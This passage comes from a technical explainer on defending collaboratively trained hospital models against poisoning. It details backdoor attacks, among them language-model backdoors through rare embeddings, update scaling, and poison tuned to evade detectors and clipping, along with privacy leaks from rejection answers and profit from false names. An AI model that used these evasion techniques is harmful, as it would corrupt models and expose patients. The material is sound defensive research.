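| Attack designed against older detectors | 95.3%, 2.0% | 93.5%, 4.9% | 65.3%, 24.6% |
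| Clean | 1.2% false alarms | 6.6% | 37.0% |

In each cell, the first percentage is the share of poisoned samples that the detector found, and the second is the share of clean samples it wrongly flagged. The attack in the first row needed to poison only 0.05% of the training data, about 25 pictures. Some of Telltale's results were worse than the figures in the paper's abstract, which are at least 95.52% detection and at most 0.61% false alarms. It found 94.65% of poisoned samples among recordings of spoken digits, and its false alarm rate was above 0.61% on clean data and under the adaptive attack.

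If these rates held for the ten hospitals, Telltale would find about 238 of 250 poisoned records and flag about 12,400 clean ones. Dropping every flagged record would still leave 98.8% of the data, and the dozen poisoned records left would probably be too few for a backdoor. But only about one flagged record in fifty would be poisoned, so a flag would be poor evidence against any particular hospital.

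The rates might not hold. The detector can start only after the model has gone through all the data many times (120 epochs in most of the CIFAR-10 tests and 400 in one), so the hospitals would have to train twice. The text experiments used small models that classified film reviews and questions. A large language model may read most of its training text only once, which produces no curve to analyse.

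Researchers also tend to test defences against one attack at a time, but in a pool of ten contributors, two might poison the data independently. In *Protecting Against Simultaneous Data Poisoning Attacks*, Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) planted several backdoors in a single model at once without much loss of accuracy on clean data.

### Contributors who rehearse

All ten hospitals need to read the checking program before they trust it with their records, so a malicious hospital can run it on its own computers first. Hospital 7 can find out exactly which of its records would fail the fixed rules or the test for duplicates within its own data. To prepare for Telltale, it could train a model on its own 100,000 records as a stand-in for the pool, try several versions of its poison, and submit the version that triggers the fewest flags.

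Such an attacker might use the adaptive attack in the table. It adds cover samples, which contain the trigger but keep their correct labels, so that the activations of poisoned and clean samples look alike. Gao and colleagues report that it had already evaded spectral signatures, activation clustering and two other detectors. Evading detection seems to have made the backdoor less reliable. In their test, the attack poisoned 0.3% of the data and added an equal number of cover samples, and the trigger worked 73.8% of the time, compared with 99.4% for a simple patch on the image.

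But the attack was designed to work against detectors that examine activations, and Telltale examines losses. Its 95.3% detection rate is therefore little evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who has read its code and designed the poison to produce ordinary loss curves. CT fell from 96.8% to 12.0% when the kind of backdoor changed, which is a reason for caution about any single figure.

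The hospitals could hide part of the test, such as the reference set, so that Hospital 7 could only try out its data against a guess. HOLMES makes every party load its data before the tests become known. If a party sees the tests and then pretends that its network has failed, it must still use the original data in the next attempt. This stops a party from tailoring its data to a particular test, but not from preparing data that would pass all the likely ones.

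Secret checking code, which a system like Citadel++ could run, would be a bad solution because even an accept-or-reject answer can reveal one bit of information about the data. Whoever wrote the code could make that answer depend on whether a certain patient has a certain disease.

### Rare diseases that look like poison

A group of 250 poisoned scans resembles a group of 250 patients with a rare disease because both are small, come mostly from one hospital, and have labels that the rest of the pool does not support. A specialist cancer centre would fail a test that compared its disease rate with those of the other hospitals, and the predictions of a model trained on the other hospitals' data would differ from many of the centre's correct diagnoses.

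Gao and colleagues found that the trained model also misclassified about 59% of the clean pictures that Telltale had wrongly flagged for two kinds of trigger. They compare these pictures to noise, but in a hospital's data, some of the records that a model cannot classify would belong to unusual patients.

A low average rate of false alarms can hide this problem. Telltale falsely flagged 0.38% of the clean samples in a set of 5,500 questions, or about 21. The smallest of the six classes had only 86 questions, so if all the false alarms had fallen there, the method could have removed about a quarter of that class with the same average rate. In the ten hospitals' pool, 1.24% false alarms would be 12,400 records, more than all 8,000 cases of the rare disease. Removing the rare cases would do the damage a saboteur might have wanted. The hospitals should therefore measure false alarms separately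 for every disease that matters to them.

Doctors could often settle such cases by looking at the records. Hospital 7's staff are allowed to see the records it supplied, so the enclave could return the flagged ones for the hospital to confirm. An honest hospital would correct its export errors and confirm that its rare patients are real, but a dishonest one would confirm every record and learn which of its poisoned ones the program had flagged.

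### What a rejection reveals

An accept-or-reject answer carries at most one bit of information. A contributor that may submit data 20 times can therefore learn up to 20 bits about whatever the check compares the data against, which is enough to single out one possibility among a million.

A program that rejects any submission containing a patient already in another hospital's data can reveal whether a particular person is a patient elsewhere. If Hospital 7 wants to know this about a certain politician, it can submit an invented record with his identity number, and a rejection means that he is. It can also search a list of 1,000 people if exactly one of them is a patient elsewhere. Hospital 7 submits half of the list, keeps whichever half contains the match, and repeats, which identifies the person in ten submissions. Unlike membership inference, this gives a certain answer and doesn't require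 waiting for the finished model.

Allowing some duplicates does not prevent the leak. If the program rejects submissions with more than 1,000 duplicates of any kind, Hospital 7 can include exactly 1,000 copies of its own records and add the politician's record as a possible 1,001st duplicate. More detailed reports leak more. An exact count of duplicates among 100,000 records could reveal nearly 17 bits in a single answer.

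A test can also leak information in the other direction, from the hospital being tested to the one that chose the test. Chang and colleagues describe a medical study in which one party wants to learn the average effect of a drug in another party's data. The first party tests whether the average is 0.01, then 0.02, and so on until a test succeeds. If it could test whether the average was above a chosen value, seven tests would be enough to find the average to two decimal places.

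### Limiting what contributors learn

The simplest protection is to allow each hospital one submission. But a careless hospital that then discovers a fault in its export script couldn't resubmit, so the hospitals could allow unlimited attempts at the checks that depend only on public rules. Hospital 7 could run those checks on its own computer, so the results reveal nothing to it about anyone else's data. Only comparisons with other hospitals or with a secret reference set need a strict limit. Chang and colleagues similarly suggest a list of permitted tests and a limit on how often parties may run them.

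When an answer has to depend on other hospitals' data, the program can add noise. It counts each matching patient once, so adding or removing one patient elsewhere changes the count by at most one. It then adds a random number from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε and compares the total with the threshold. This satisfies differential privacy. At ε = 0.1 the noise averages about 10 in size, which hardly matters for a threshold of 1,000. By the formula given earlier, an attacker who starts at 50% confidence that the politician is a patient elsewhere can reach at most 52.5%. After 20 such answers, ε adds up to 2 and the limit rises to 88%, so the program still has to count submissions.

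Eichner, Ramage and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Federated Computations*, explain how an attacker can get around the noise added to a computation's results by running it repeatedly. If each run adds fresh noise, the average of many results comes close to the true value. Reusing the same noise doesn't help, because the attacker can run the computation with and without one person's data and subtract one result from the other.

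The machine's operator may also be able to restore an enclave to an earlier saved state, or start several copies from one state, each running as if it were the first. To prevent this, the design by Eichner and colleagues uses a long-running service in an enclave that holds the decryption keys, records every use of the data, and blocks any use beyond the declared limit. Citadel++ has a cruder form of this protection. Its key service does not keep the keys, so the other nine hospitals can refuse if Hospital 7 asks for a twentieth attempt.

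The program could also remove suspicious records silently. Hospital 7 would then learn nothing from the check, although it could still try its trigger on the finished model. But honest hospitals would never find out that their software had been mislabelling patients.

### Distribution tests without an enclave

Some hospitals may not trust enclaves. In federated learning, the coordinator has to filter model updates instead. Under secure multi-party computation, the servers can test the hidden records. HOLMES speeds up these tests by having each hospital do most of the computation on its own readable data and prove that the result is correct.

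Every hospital loads its dataset into both the multi-party computation and a zero-knowledge proof system, and a consistency check confirms that the two copies match. Each hospital then computes its own statistics, such as a mean or a histogram, and proves to each of the other nine that they are correct. These proofs can run in parallel. Only the last step, comparing statistics from several hospitals, uses the multi-party computation. The method is secure even if nine of the ten hospitals collude.

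Tests on several characteristics at once needed another idea. Four characteristics with 50 possible values each give 6.25 million groups. To hide which group a patient belongs to, a straightforward protocol has to touch all of them for every record. HOLMES instead assigns each group b a random sign s(b), either +1 or −1, and computes

T = Σ s(b) · d(b)

where d(b) is the difference between the observed and expected counts in group b. The square of T equals, on average, the sum of the squared differences, which is what a chi-squared test without the division by E needs. The protocol repeats this with 200 sets of signs and averages the squares, so it does 200 small computations per record instead of 6.25 million.

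Chang and colleagues timed the protocol with ten parties of 100,000 records each, as with the ten hospitals. Checking that every value lay within a permitted range took 31 to 44 seconds, depending on the width of the range, compared with 43 minutes to 2.1 hours for ordinary multi-party computation. A test on four characteristics with ten values each took about 9 minutes, compared with an estimated 25 hours.

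In HOLMES, the parties choose which tests to run, and Chang and colleagues know of no systematic way to decide which ones an application needs. The available tests cover ranges, averages, variances and histograms, so a backdoor of 250 records would pass them for the same reasons it would pass checks in an enclave. Detecting the backdoor from the loss curves would require training the model inside the multi-party computation as well.

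## Limiting the influence of any one contributor

A backdoor of 250 records can pass every automated test of the data, so the hospitals can also limit how far any one contributor can move the model, whether or not a test has found anything wrong. These limits are easiest to apply in federated learning, where a coordinator combines the hospitals' ten updates into one. Robust aggregation is a combining rule that prevents a minority of bad updates from moving the result far.

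### How one contributor controls an average

Coordinators usually average the updates. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that a single participant can dictate the average. If one of ten hospitals wants the average to equal U, it sends 10U minus the sum of the other nine updates.

Hospital 7 doesn't need to know the other updates exactly. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) describes a simpler method that works late in training, when honest updates are small. The attacker trains a backdoored copy of the current model, takes the difference between the two models and multiplies it by the number of participants. Averaging divides by the same number, so the new joint model ends up close to the backdoored copy. Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021) used this method in *RoFL* to plant a backdoor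 in a model that reads handwritten digits. One of the 30 participants in a round multiplied its update by 30, and the attack took a single round.

### Rules that resist extreme updates

Let n hospitals send updates v₁ to vₙ, each with one number per weight, and let ‖v‖ be the length of an update, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Norm clipping shortens every update that is longer than a limit M:

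clipped vᵢ = vᵢ / max(1, ‖vᵢ‖/M)

The coordinator then averages as usual. With ten hospitals, each can add at most M/10 to the length of the average in any round.

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed two rules that treat each weight separately. For weight k, the coordinate-wise median is

gₖ = median(v₁ₖ, …, vₙₖ)

For each model weight, the trimmed mean discards the b largest and b smallest of the n contributors' values and averages the remaining n − 2b. The number b must be at least the number of bad contributors and less than half of n.

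Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, compares whole updates. It assumes at most f bad contributors and gives each update a score

s(i) = Σ ‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖²

in which the sum runs over the n − f − 2 updates closest to vᵢ. The update with the lowest score becomes the result, and Krum ignores the rest. Summing over all the updates would let two attackers cooperate. One could send an extreme update that drags the centre of the group away from the honest hospitals, and the other could send that centre, which would then have the lowest score. Krum requires n to be greater than 2f + 2, so ten hospitals can tolerate at most three bad ones.

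Suppose five hospitals propose changes to a single weight. Four honest ones send 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4, and the fifth sends 100.

| Rule | Combined change |
|---|---|
| Average of the four honest values | 1.08 |
| Average of all five | 20.86 |
| Average after clipping at M = 2 | 1.26 |
| Median | 1.10 |
| Trimmed mean, b = 1 | 1.17 |
| Krum, f = 1 | 1.00 |

Krum's scores for the honest values, in the same order, are 0.13, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.25, and the extreme value scores about 19,500. If a second hospital had sent 100 instead of 1.4, the trimmed mean would have discarded only one of the two extreme values and come to about 34.

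Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, argue that all such rules have the same weakness, which is that the coordinator has no update it knows to be good. Their coordinator computes its own update v₀ from a small reference set. It gives each hospital a trust score based on the cosine of the angle between the two updates:

Tᵢ = max(0, vᵢ·v₀ / (‖vᵢ‖ ‖v₀‖))

It then rescales every update to the length of v₀ and takes the average, weighted by trust:

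g = (1/ΣTⱼ) · Σ Tᵢ (‖v₀‖/‖vᵢ‖) vᵢ

Suppose the model has only two weights and v₀ is (3, 4), which has length 5. An honest update of (4, 3) gets a trust score of 0.96. An attacker's update of (−30, −40) points in the opposite direction from v₀ and gets 0. An attacker's update of (0, 50) gets 0.8, but FLTrust rescales it to (0, 5). The attacker gains nothing by sending a larger update, but a malicious update still counts if it points in roughly the same direction as v₀.

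In tests by Cao and colleagues on handwritten digits, an attack designed for Krum raised the error of a Krum-trained model from 10% to 90%, no better than random guessing. FLTrust's error stayed at 4% with a reference set of fewer than 100 examples, even when 60% of the participants cooperated in an attack designed against FLTrust itself. That attack tried to push the whole model in the wrong direction, which a general reference set can reveal. A set that small would contain hardly any cases of a rare disease, so it would be little help in detecting an attack aimed at that disease.

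### Where the rule can run

All these rules except clipping compare the updates with one another or with a reference, so some program has to read the updates. A coordinator program in an enclave can apply the agreed rule and release only the combined result, without showing the individual updates to the coordinator's staff.

The enclave arrangement that pools everyone's records produces no separate updates, because each batch mixes the records of all ten hospitals. To apply a median, the program would have to sort each batch by hospital and compute ten gradients. The arithmetic would be about the same, since every record still goes through the model once, but the program would have to hold ten gradients in memory at once. This adds far less overhead than limiting every record separately, which Capano and colleagues found can slow the training of a small network by a factor of 200 if done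 naively.

Pooled training in an enclave also rules out the strongest attacks in this section. A participant in federated learning can send any update it likes, including one multiplied by 30, which Lycklama and colleagues call model poisoning. A contributor to an enclave supplies only records, from which the attested program computes the gradient, so it is limited to what they call data poisoning. Most published attacks on robust aggregation are model poisoning, so their results overstate the harm Hospital 7 could do to a model trained in an enclave.

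Secure aggregation makes the rules hardest to apply, because the coordinator cannot clip an update it cannot see, and Hospital 7 would not clip its own. Lycklama and colleagues therefore have each participant prove that its update is short enough. The participant sends three things:

1. its masked update, as in ordinary secure aggregation;
2. a cryptographic commitment to the values;
3. a zero-knowledge proof that the committed values stay within the limit.

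Multiplying all the participants' commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their updates. The coordinator can use this to check that the values in the proofs are the ones that went into the total.

The proofs take more computation as the model grows. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024) reviews Bulletproofs, the proof system RoFL uses, and explains that the length of a proof grows with the logarithm of the number of values, while the time to produce and check it grows in proportion to that number. Going from a million weights to a billion would therefore make each proof only about 1.5 times as long, but would take about 1,000 times as much computation in every round. Lycklama and colleagues report that RoFL can handle models of the size that companies train by federated learning, which are often small enough to run on a phone.

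*EIFFeL* (2021) describes a more general system that can enforce any agreed check on hidden updates and leave out those that fail. With 100 participants, 10% of them poisoning, it trained a digit classifier as accurate as one trained without poisoning. Each round took 2.4 seconds, but digit classifiers are among the smallest models in use. Krum is harder to run on hidden updates because it needs the distance between every pair of them. *ByzSecAgg* (2023) presents a secure aggregation protocol designed around Krum.

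### When honest hospitals differ

Robust rules depend on honest updates being similar to one another. The proof for Krum requires all honest participants to draw their data from the same source, and it limits how much their updates may vary. With ten hospitals, one of them bad, the typical distance between an honest update and the true gradient must be less than 21% of the gradient's length. With three bad hospitals, the limit falls to 11%. Larger batches reduce the variation, but the true gradient shrinks as the model approaches its best setting and the variation does not, so the guarantee eventually stops holding.

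Real hospitals' updates also differ in ways that larger batches cannot remove. Suppose one weight matters only for a rare disease, which only the specialist centre treats. The other nine hospitals propose a change of 0, and the centre proposes 5. The average is 0.5, so the model starts to learn the disease. The median is 0, and so is the trimmed mean, because it discards the 5 as an outlier. Krum picks one hospital's whole update and is least likely to pick the centre's. All three rules would block the centre's contribution in every round, although pooling such knowledge was a reason to train jointly.

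Like the tests in the enclave, these rules cannot separate specialists from poisoners. They would also block a backdoor that Hospital 7 tried to plant in a weight that only its own data affect.

Researchers have tried to reduce the harm to honest outliers by processing the updates before combining them. *ByzFL* (2025), a software framework for testing robust aggregation, includes four such steps. Two of them are nearest-neighbour mixing, which averages each update with the ones closest to it, and bucketing, which averages the updates in small groups. Both make the honest updates more alike, which helps the median or Krum stay near their centre. A lone specialist's update still loses most of its distinctive content, because these steps average it with updates from hospitals that have never seen the disease.

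Krum also loses information when nobody attacks, since each round uses one hospital's update and discards the other nine. *Approximate Agreement Algorithms for Byzantine Collaborative Learning* (2025) proves that Krum's error, measured against the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates), has no finite bound even if every update is honest. This doesn't show that Krum's choice is far from the geometric median, because the error is a ratio whose denominator is zero when there are no attackers, so any gap between the two counts as infinite.

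### Attacks that stay within the permitted range

An attacker who knows the rule has no reason to send 100, because 1.1 has the same effect. In the five-hospital example, the median without the attacker would be 1.05, halfway between 1.0 and 1.1. Sending any value of 1.1 or more raises the median to 1.1, and sending 1.0 or less lowers it to 1.0. A shift of 0.05 is small, but the attacker can choose its direction for every weight and repeat it in every round. If the hospital that sent 1.4 joins the attack, the two can set the median anywhere from 0.8 to 1.1, the whole range of the three honest values. Yin and colleagues warn that even a few bad participants who send moderate values can do significant damage.

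The attack that defeated Krum in the tests by Cao and colleagues exploits this freedom. In each round, the attacker works out which way the honest updates alone would move each weight, then searches for updates that push the combined result as far as possible the other way under the rule being used. The method works for any rule whose formula the attacker knows, and the ten hospitals would have to publish theirs. The strongest version also assumes that the attacker can see every honest update, which an enclave would prevent.

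Yin and colleagues also proved how much damage remains unavoidable. Suppose h hospitals have r records each and a share α of the hospitals is bad. For a simple class of models, no method can reduce the error below roughly

(1/√r) · (α + 1/√h)

The trimmed mean comes close to this limit. If one hospital in ten is bad, α is 0.1 and 1/√h is about 0.32, so, ignoring constants, the bad hospital adds about a third to the error that chance already causes. This is a good result against an attacker who wants to ruin the model. But the formula measures the model's overall error, which a backdoor barely affects.

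### Backdoors under a clipping limit

Clipping stops the crudest backdoors. Sun and colleagues trained a digit classifier on the handwriting of 3,383 people, 30 of whom took part in each round. One attacker took part in every round and tried to make the model read certain writers' sevens as ones. The researchers assumed that the attacker knew the limit M on update length and always stayed within it. In most rounds, 90% of the honest updates were shorter than 2. A limit of 3 stopped the attack with almost no loss of accuracy, but a limit of 5 did not stop it.

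Lycklama and colleagues found that success depends on what the attacker targets. When the backdoor concerned common inputs, such as ordinary sevens or green cars, a suitable limit defeated three attack methods designed to evade clipping. Many honest participants hold such images, and their updates pull the model back towards the right answer in every round. Clipping was much less effective for rare inputs, such as sevens written in the European style or aeroplanes in one airline's colours. Few honest participants have any of these, so nobody corrects the false lesson, and a modest update is enough to teach it. (A trigger invented by the attacker is rarer still, since it appears in no honest record at all.)

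Other attacks from the same period also survived clipping. *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (2022) describes an attack on language models that changes only the numbers representing a few rare words. Clipping delayed the backdoor slightly, but the backdoor still became nearly as effective as it was without clipping, unless the limit was tight enough to hurt the model's ordinary performance. *FTA* (2023) reports a backdoor that defeated eight published defences. One was a form of clipping that set a new limit in every round from the average length of the updates, and the trigger still worked more than 98% of the time on handwriting data. In *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020), backdoors in a model trained on Reddit comments still worked 60% to 70% of the time with clipping.

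Later defences combine several rules. FLAME groups similar updates, clips them and adds noise, and another defence limits any update far from the median. *DOPA* (2025), which concerns backdoors planted by a single participant, lists both. FedDF trains a new model to imitate the participants' models on a shared public dataset instead of combining their updates. Of the four defences in the 2026 privacy-poisoning experiments described earlier, only one removed the attacker and nobody else.

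The published success rates do not transfer directly to the ten hospitals. In the tests by Sun and colleagues and by Lycklama and colleagues, attackers supplied about 3% of the updates in a round, and Sun and colleagues found that the attack weakened when fewer than 1% of all users were malicious. Hospital 7 would supply 10% of the updates in every round, but in an enclave it could influence those updates only through its records.

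### One model and one vote for each hospital

In SafeNet, the system that Chaudhari and colleagues built for MPC, each owner trains a complete model on its own data, so there are no updates to combine. The owner keeps back 10% of its records for validation, then splits the model and those records into secret shares for the servers. The servers test every model on everyone's validation records, without seeing those records, and exclude models below an agreed accuracy. To classify a new patient, the servers run the remaining models and return the answer with the most votes.

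A poisoned dataset can corrupt only its owner's model, so it can change only one vote. Let c₁ be the number of votes for the winning answer and c₂ the number for the runner-up. The answer is safe against any t corrupted contributors, where

t = ⌈(c₁ − c₂)/2⌉ − 1

and the brackets mean rounding up. Suppose ten models vote eight to two that a scan shows disease. The gap is six, so t = 3 − 1 = 2. If two contributors change their votes, the result is still six to four. If three do, it is a five-to-five tie. A vote of six to four gives t = 0, because a single changed vote produces a tie.

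The guarantee holds whatever the corrupted contributors do, even if they supply a model with made-up weights. It also doesn't depend on the number of poisoned records, so Hospital 7 gains nothing by supplying 100,000 instead of 250. Each answer has its own margin, which a doctor could see next to the diagnosis.

One poisoned owner in 20 could plant the backdoor described earlier in a jointly trained model, but it never worked in SafeNet with up to nine poisoned owners. The models in that test only had to distinguish ones from sevens. On photographs of clothing, the defence held against a backdoor from up to four of ten owners. It was weaker when the attacker chose images that were already hard for the models to classify. One poisoned owner in ten could cause the wrong answer on 32% of those images, because the honest models disagreed about them.

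The vote's effect on accuracy varied by dataset. On the clothing photographs, with one owner poisoned, the vote was right 84.4% of the time and the pooled model 84.1%. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, the vote reached 62.8%, compared with 65% for a model trained on all the data and 54% for a single owner's model. But the vote was often close. Only 51.9% of the test images got a correct answer that one corrupted owner could not have changed, and only 39.8% got one that two could not have changed.

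Chaudhari and colleagues also calculated how many bad owners the system can tolerate on average. If each honest model is wrong with a probability of at most p and the models' errors are independent, the number must be below

n(1 − 2p) / (2(1 − p))

For ten hospitals, this allows four bad ones when p is 0.1 and two when p is 0.3. Assuming independence is optimistic, because hospitals that use the same scanners and textbooks are likely to make the same mistakes.

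Voting has the same problem with specialists as the median, but worse. If Hospital 7 holds nearly all the cases of a rare disease, the other nine models never learn to recognise it, and they outvote the only one that does. The ensemble's accuracy fell as the owners' data became less alike. Chaudhari and colleagues suggest that owners try SafeNet first, because it takes little computation, and switch to ordinary joint training if its accuracy on the validation records is poor.

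SafeNet needs little training time in MPC because each owner trains on its own computers. For one neural network, it needed 39 times less time in MPC than training the same network there. But each prediction took about 26 milliseconds instead of 3.5, because the servers have to run ten models. Most of this extra time disappears if all the owners start from the same public model and retrain only its last layers, but this relies on nobody having tampered with the public model.

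An enclave could run the same scheme by training ten models, one on each hospital's records, and releasing only the votes. This would also block the privacy attack in which mislabelled copies of a patient's record from another hospital turn that patient into an outlier, because Hospital 7's records would never enter the same training run as that patient's. However, the hospitals would have only a service that answers questions, without a joint model they could adapt to their own patients.

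### How differential privacy limits a poisoner

Differential privacy limits the influence of any one record, and so of a poisoner who supplies one. The limit for several records follows by applying the definition repeatedly. Let D be the honest pool, D′ the same pool with k poisoned records added, and S the set of models that misdiagnose a certain patient. Adding the records one at a time multiplies the probability by at most e^ε at each step, which gives

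Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] ≤ e^(kε) · Pr[M(D) ∈ S] + δ(1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε))

Suppose training on honest data has a 1% chance of producing a model that misdiagnoses the patient, and δ is negligible. At ε = 1, one poisoned record can raise the chance to at most 2.7%, two records to 7.4%, three to 20% and four to 55%. With five records the formula gives 148%, so it no longer limits the chance.

A backdoor takes hundreds of records, and the formula does not include their share of the pool. To keep the bound for 250 poisoned records at about 12% in this example, the hospitals would need ε = 0.01, and the term with δ would still grow to about 1,100 times δ. Adding honest contributors helps only indirectly, because the program can hide each record in a larger pool with less damage to accuracy, which lets the hospitals use a smaller ε.

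The hospitals could instead apply the definition to whole contributors, so that D and D′ differ by everything Hospital 7 supplied. The bound would then hold however many records Hospital 7 poisoned, but the program would have to add enough noise to hide a tenth of the data. If the program clips each hospital's update to length M, the sum of ten updates is at most 10M long. Typical noise, with a standard deviation of M on each weight, has a length of about 1,000M in a model with a million weights. Noise that large averages out over a very large number of participants, such as the phones that train Google's keyboard, but not over ten hospitals.

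Much less noise than the proof requires can still weaken a backdoor. In the digit experiment by Sun and colleagues, a clipping limit of 5 failed by itself but worked better with a little added noise, for which they claim no privacy guarantee. In the 2020 study of Reddit comments, a similar combination left the backdoor working more than half the time. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) describes a test of noise and clipping on a model that predicts the next word. The backdoor still worked when the attacker controlled 50 of the 1,000 participants in one round, and the settings that stopped it also greatly reduced the model's accuracy.

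## Measuring what each contribution is worth

Limits on influence apply equally to a hospital with excellent records and one with useless records. Contributors often also want contribution valuation, a score for how much each dataset improved the joint model.

One reason to measure each hospital's contribution is to divide the fee if the hospitals license the finished model to a manufacturer. An equal split would pay Hospital 7 a tenth even if it had 20,000 real patients and invented the rest, and payment per record would reward it for exporting every patient ten times. The hospitals could also use the score to decide who receives the model.

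Another reason to measure what each contribution is worth is to reject data that do not help. In *What is your data worth?*, Ghorbani and Zou (2019) scored each of 1,000 UK patients whose records trained a model to predict cancer. Removing the lowest-scoring patients made the predictions more accurate.

### Leave-one-out and the Shapley value

Let U(S) be the accuracy, on an agreed test set, of a model trained only on the contributions in group S. Suppose two hospitals, A and B, train a model together, and a model trained on no data is correct half the time.

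| Training data | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 50 |
| A | 70 |
| B | 66 |
| A and B | 80 |

A contributor's leave-one-out value is the accuracy the model loses when trained without that contributor's data. A's value is 80 − 66 = 14 points and B's is 80 − 70 = 10 points. These add up to 24 of the 30 points gained from the two hospitals' data, because the model can learn some of the same things from either hospital.

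The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides the winnings of a group among its members. Imagine that the hospitals join one at a time, and credit each with the rise in accuracy when it joins. If A joins first, A gets 20 and B gets 10. If B joins first, B gets 16 and A gets 14. Averaging the two orders gives A 17 and B 13, which add up to 30. For n contributors, the value of contributor i is

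φᵢ = (1/n) · Σ [U(S ∪ {i}) − U(S)] / C(n−1, |S|)

The sum runs over every group S that does not include i, and C(n−1, |S|) is the number of groups of that size.

Ghorbani and Zou argue for this formula from three conditions. A contributor whose data never change the accuracy should get a score of zero. Two contributors whose data always add the same amount should get the same score. If a test has several parts, a contributor's score for the whole test should be the sum of their scores for the parts. They show that only the Shapley formula, up to a constant factor, meets all three conditions.

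The main obstacle is the amount of computation. Ten hospitals form 1,023 groups with at least one member, and the formula requires a trained model for each. If training on the full pool takes a day and training time is proportional to the amount of data, the calculation takes more than 500 days. Scoring each of the million records separately would require 2 to the power of a million models. Ghorbani and Zou therefore add data in random orders, average the results, and stop each order once adding more data hardly changes the accuracy.

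### Cheaper Shapley values

A nearest-neighbour model needs no training. It gives a new patient the diagnosis of the most similar patient on file, or the most common diagnosis among the K most similar. *Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* (2019) shows how to compute exact Shapley values for such a model in time proportional to N log N for N records. Its experiments used up to ten million records.

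The method is easiest to follow when K is 1. For one test patient, the program sorts the training records from the most similar (record 1) to the least similar (record N). Let cᵢ be 1 if record i has the correct diagnosis for that patient, and 0 otherwise. The program then works backwards:

s_N = c_N / N

sᵢ = sᵢ₊₁ + (cᵢ − cᵢ₊₁) / i

Suppose the test patient is diseased and there are three training records. The most similar record is wrongly labelled "healthy", and the other two are labelled "diseased". The two "diseased" records score 1/3 each, and the mislabelled one scores 1/3 − 1 = −2/3. The program repeats this for every test patient and averages each record's scores. A hospital's score can be the sum of its records' scores.

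These scores measure what a record is worth to a nearest-neighbour model, which may differ from its worth to the network that the hospitals actually train. Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, instead score the records during the real training run. Their method, In-Run Data Shapley, divides the credit for each small change to the weights among the records in that batch. In its simplest form, the score of record z is

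v(z) = Σ ηₜ · (gₜ(test) · gₜ(z))

where the sum runs over the steps t whose batch contains z, ηₜ is the step size, and gₜ(test) and gₜ(z) are the gradients for the test data and for the record. The dot multiplies the two gradients number by number and adds the products. If a model has two weights and the test gradient is (2, 1), a record with gradient (1, 3) contributes 5 times the step size. A record with gradient (−2, −1) would push the model the wrong way and gets −5 times the step size.

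Computing a separate gradient for every record would make training many times slower. Wang, Mittal and colleagues obtain the products from numbers that ordinary training already calculates, so this version takes hardly any extra time. A more accurate version, which accounts for how records in a batch overlap, takes about twice as long as ordinary training. When they applied it to GPT-2, a small language model, about 16% of the training texts received negative scores. A new model trained without those texts reached the same test loss in about 25% fewer steps.

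The original method works for plain gradient descent, and *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) addresses Adam, a popular alternative. For the ten hospitals, a program in the enclave could compute the scores while it trains the joint model, if it has the test set before training starts.

### Copies and false names

Now add a third contributor, C, whose data are an exact copy of A's. C alone gives an accuracy of 70, A and C together also give 70, B and C give 80, and all three give 80. Whichever of A and C joins first gets the credit, and the other gets nothing. Averaging over the six possible orders changes the scores as follows:

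| Contributors | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 17 | 13 | – |
| A, B and C | 9 | 12 | 9 |

If A secretly owns C, A's total rises from 17 to 18 and B loses 1, although the model is no better. If C is a stranger who copied A's data, A loses 8. The leave-one-out value would fall to zero for both A and C, since removing either one alone doesn't make the model worse.

Each further copy adds less to A's total. With k identical datasets in the pool, B's score is 10 + 6/(k + 1), so A's total can approach 20 but never reach it. The gain can be larger when the contributors start out equal. In an example from *A Marketplace for Data* (2018), two sellers with identical data each get half the payment, but a seller who submits its data twice gets two thirds. *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) proves that submitting a copy under a second name never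 lowers a contributor's total Shapley payment when data add less value the more the others have already supplied. In an experiment in *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019), one party held images of the digits 0 and 8, and another held 2 and 8. As the second party added replicas, its combined score rose and the honest party's fell.

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, simulated a market with eight contributors. A contributor that duplicated its data and spread the copies over several identities collected 1.74 times what it would have earned honestly. When the program first grouped near-identical records and scored each group once, the ratio fell to 0.96.

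Grouping does not help when a contributor splits its data among several names without copying anything, because the pieces do not resemble one another. Splitting data under three names multiplied the payment by 1.60 without grouping and by 1.61 with it. Burnat and Davidson prove that no method can pay exact Shapley values to every registered name and also make false names unprofitable. In their example, a model works only with the data of both A and B, so each gets half the payment. If A submits its data in two halves under different names, and the model works only with both halves, there are three equally necessary names and A gets two thirds.

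A loose standard of similarity makes splitting more profitable, because the program also groups honest contributors with similar records. In the simulation, it raised the gain from splitting to 1.84 times the honest payment.

*Faithful Group Shapley Value* (2025) proposes scoring every record separately and giving each group the sum, so a contributor cannot profit by splitting its data among several groups. Copied data still count as new records, however. The ten hospitals have a simpler protection, because the enclave accepts data only from registered contributors, and the hospitals can check that each registration belongs to a separate institution.

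Secrecy also makes it harder for one hospital to copy another's data, because Hospital 7 never sees Hospital 3's records. But both may have bought the same collection of scans. The enclave's duplicate check would find the overlap but could not show who had the scans first, so the program would have to split the credit by an agreed rule.

### Scoring data that the buyer cannot see

Suppose Hospital 7 offers its records to the other nine for a fee. *Reliable and Private Utility Signaling for Data Markets* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the two usual ways to show what data are worth before a sale. The seller can run the buyer's test and report the result, but it has a reason to exaggerate. Or the seller can hand over the data for testing, but then the buyer has the data before paying.

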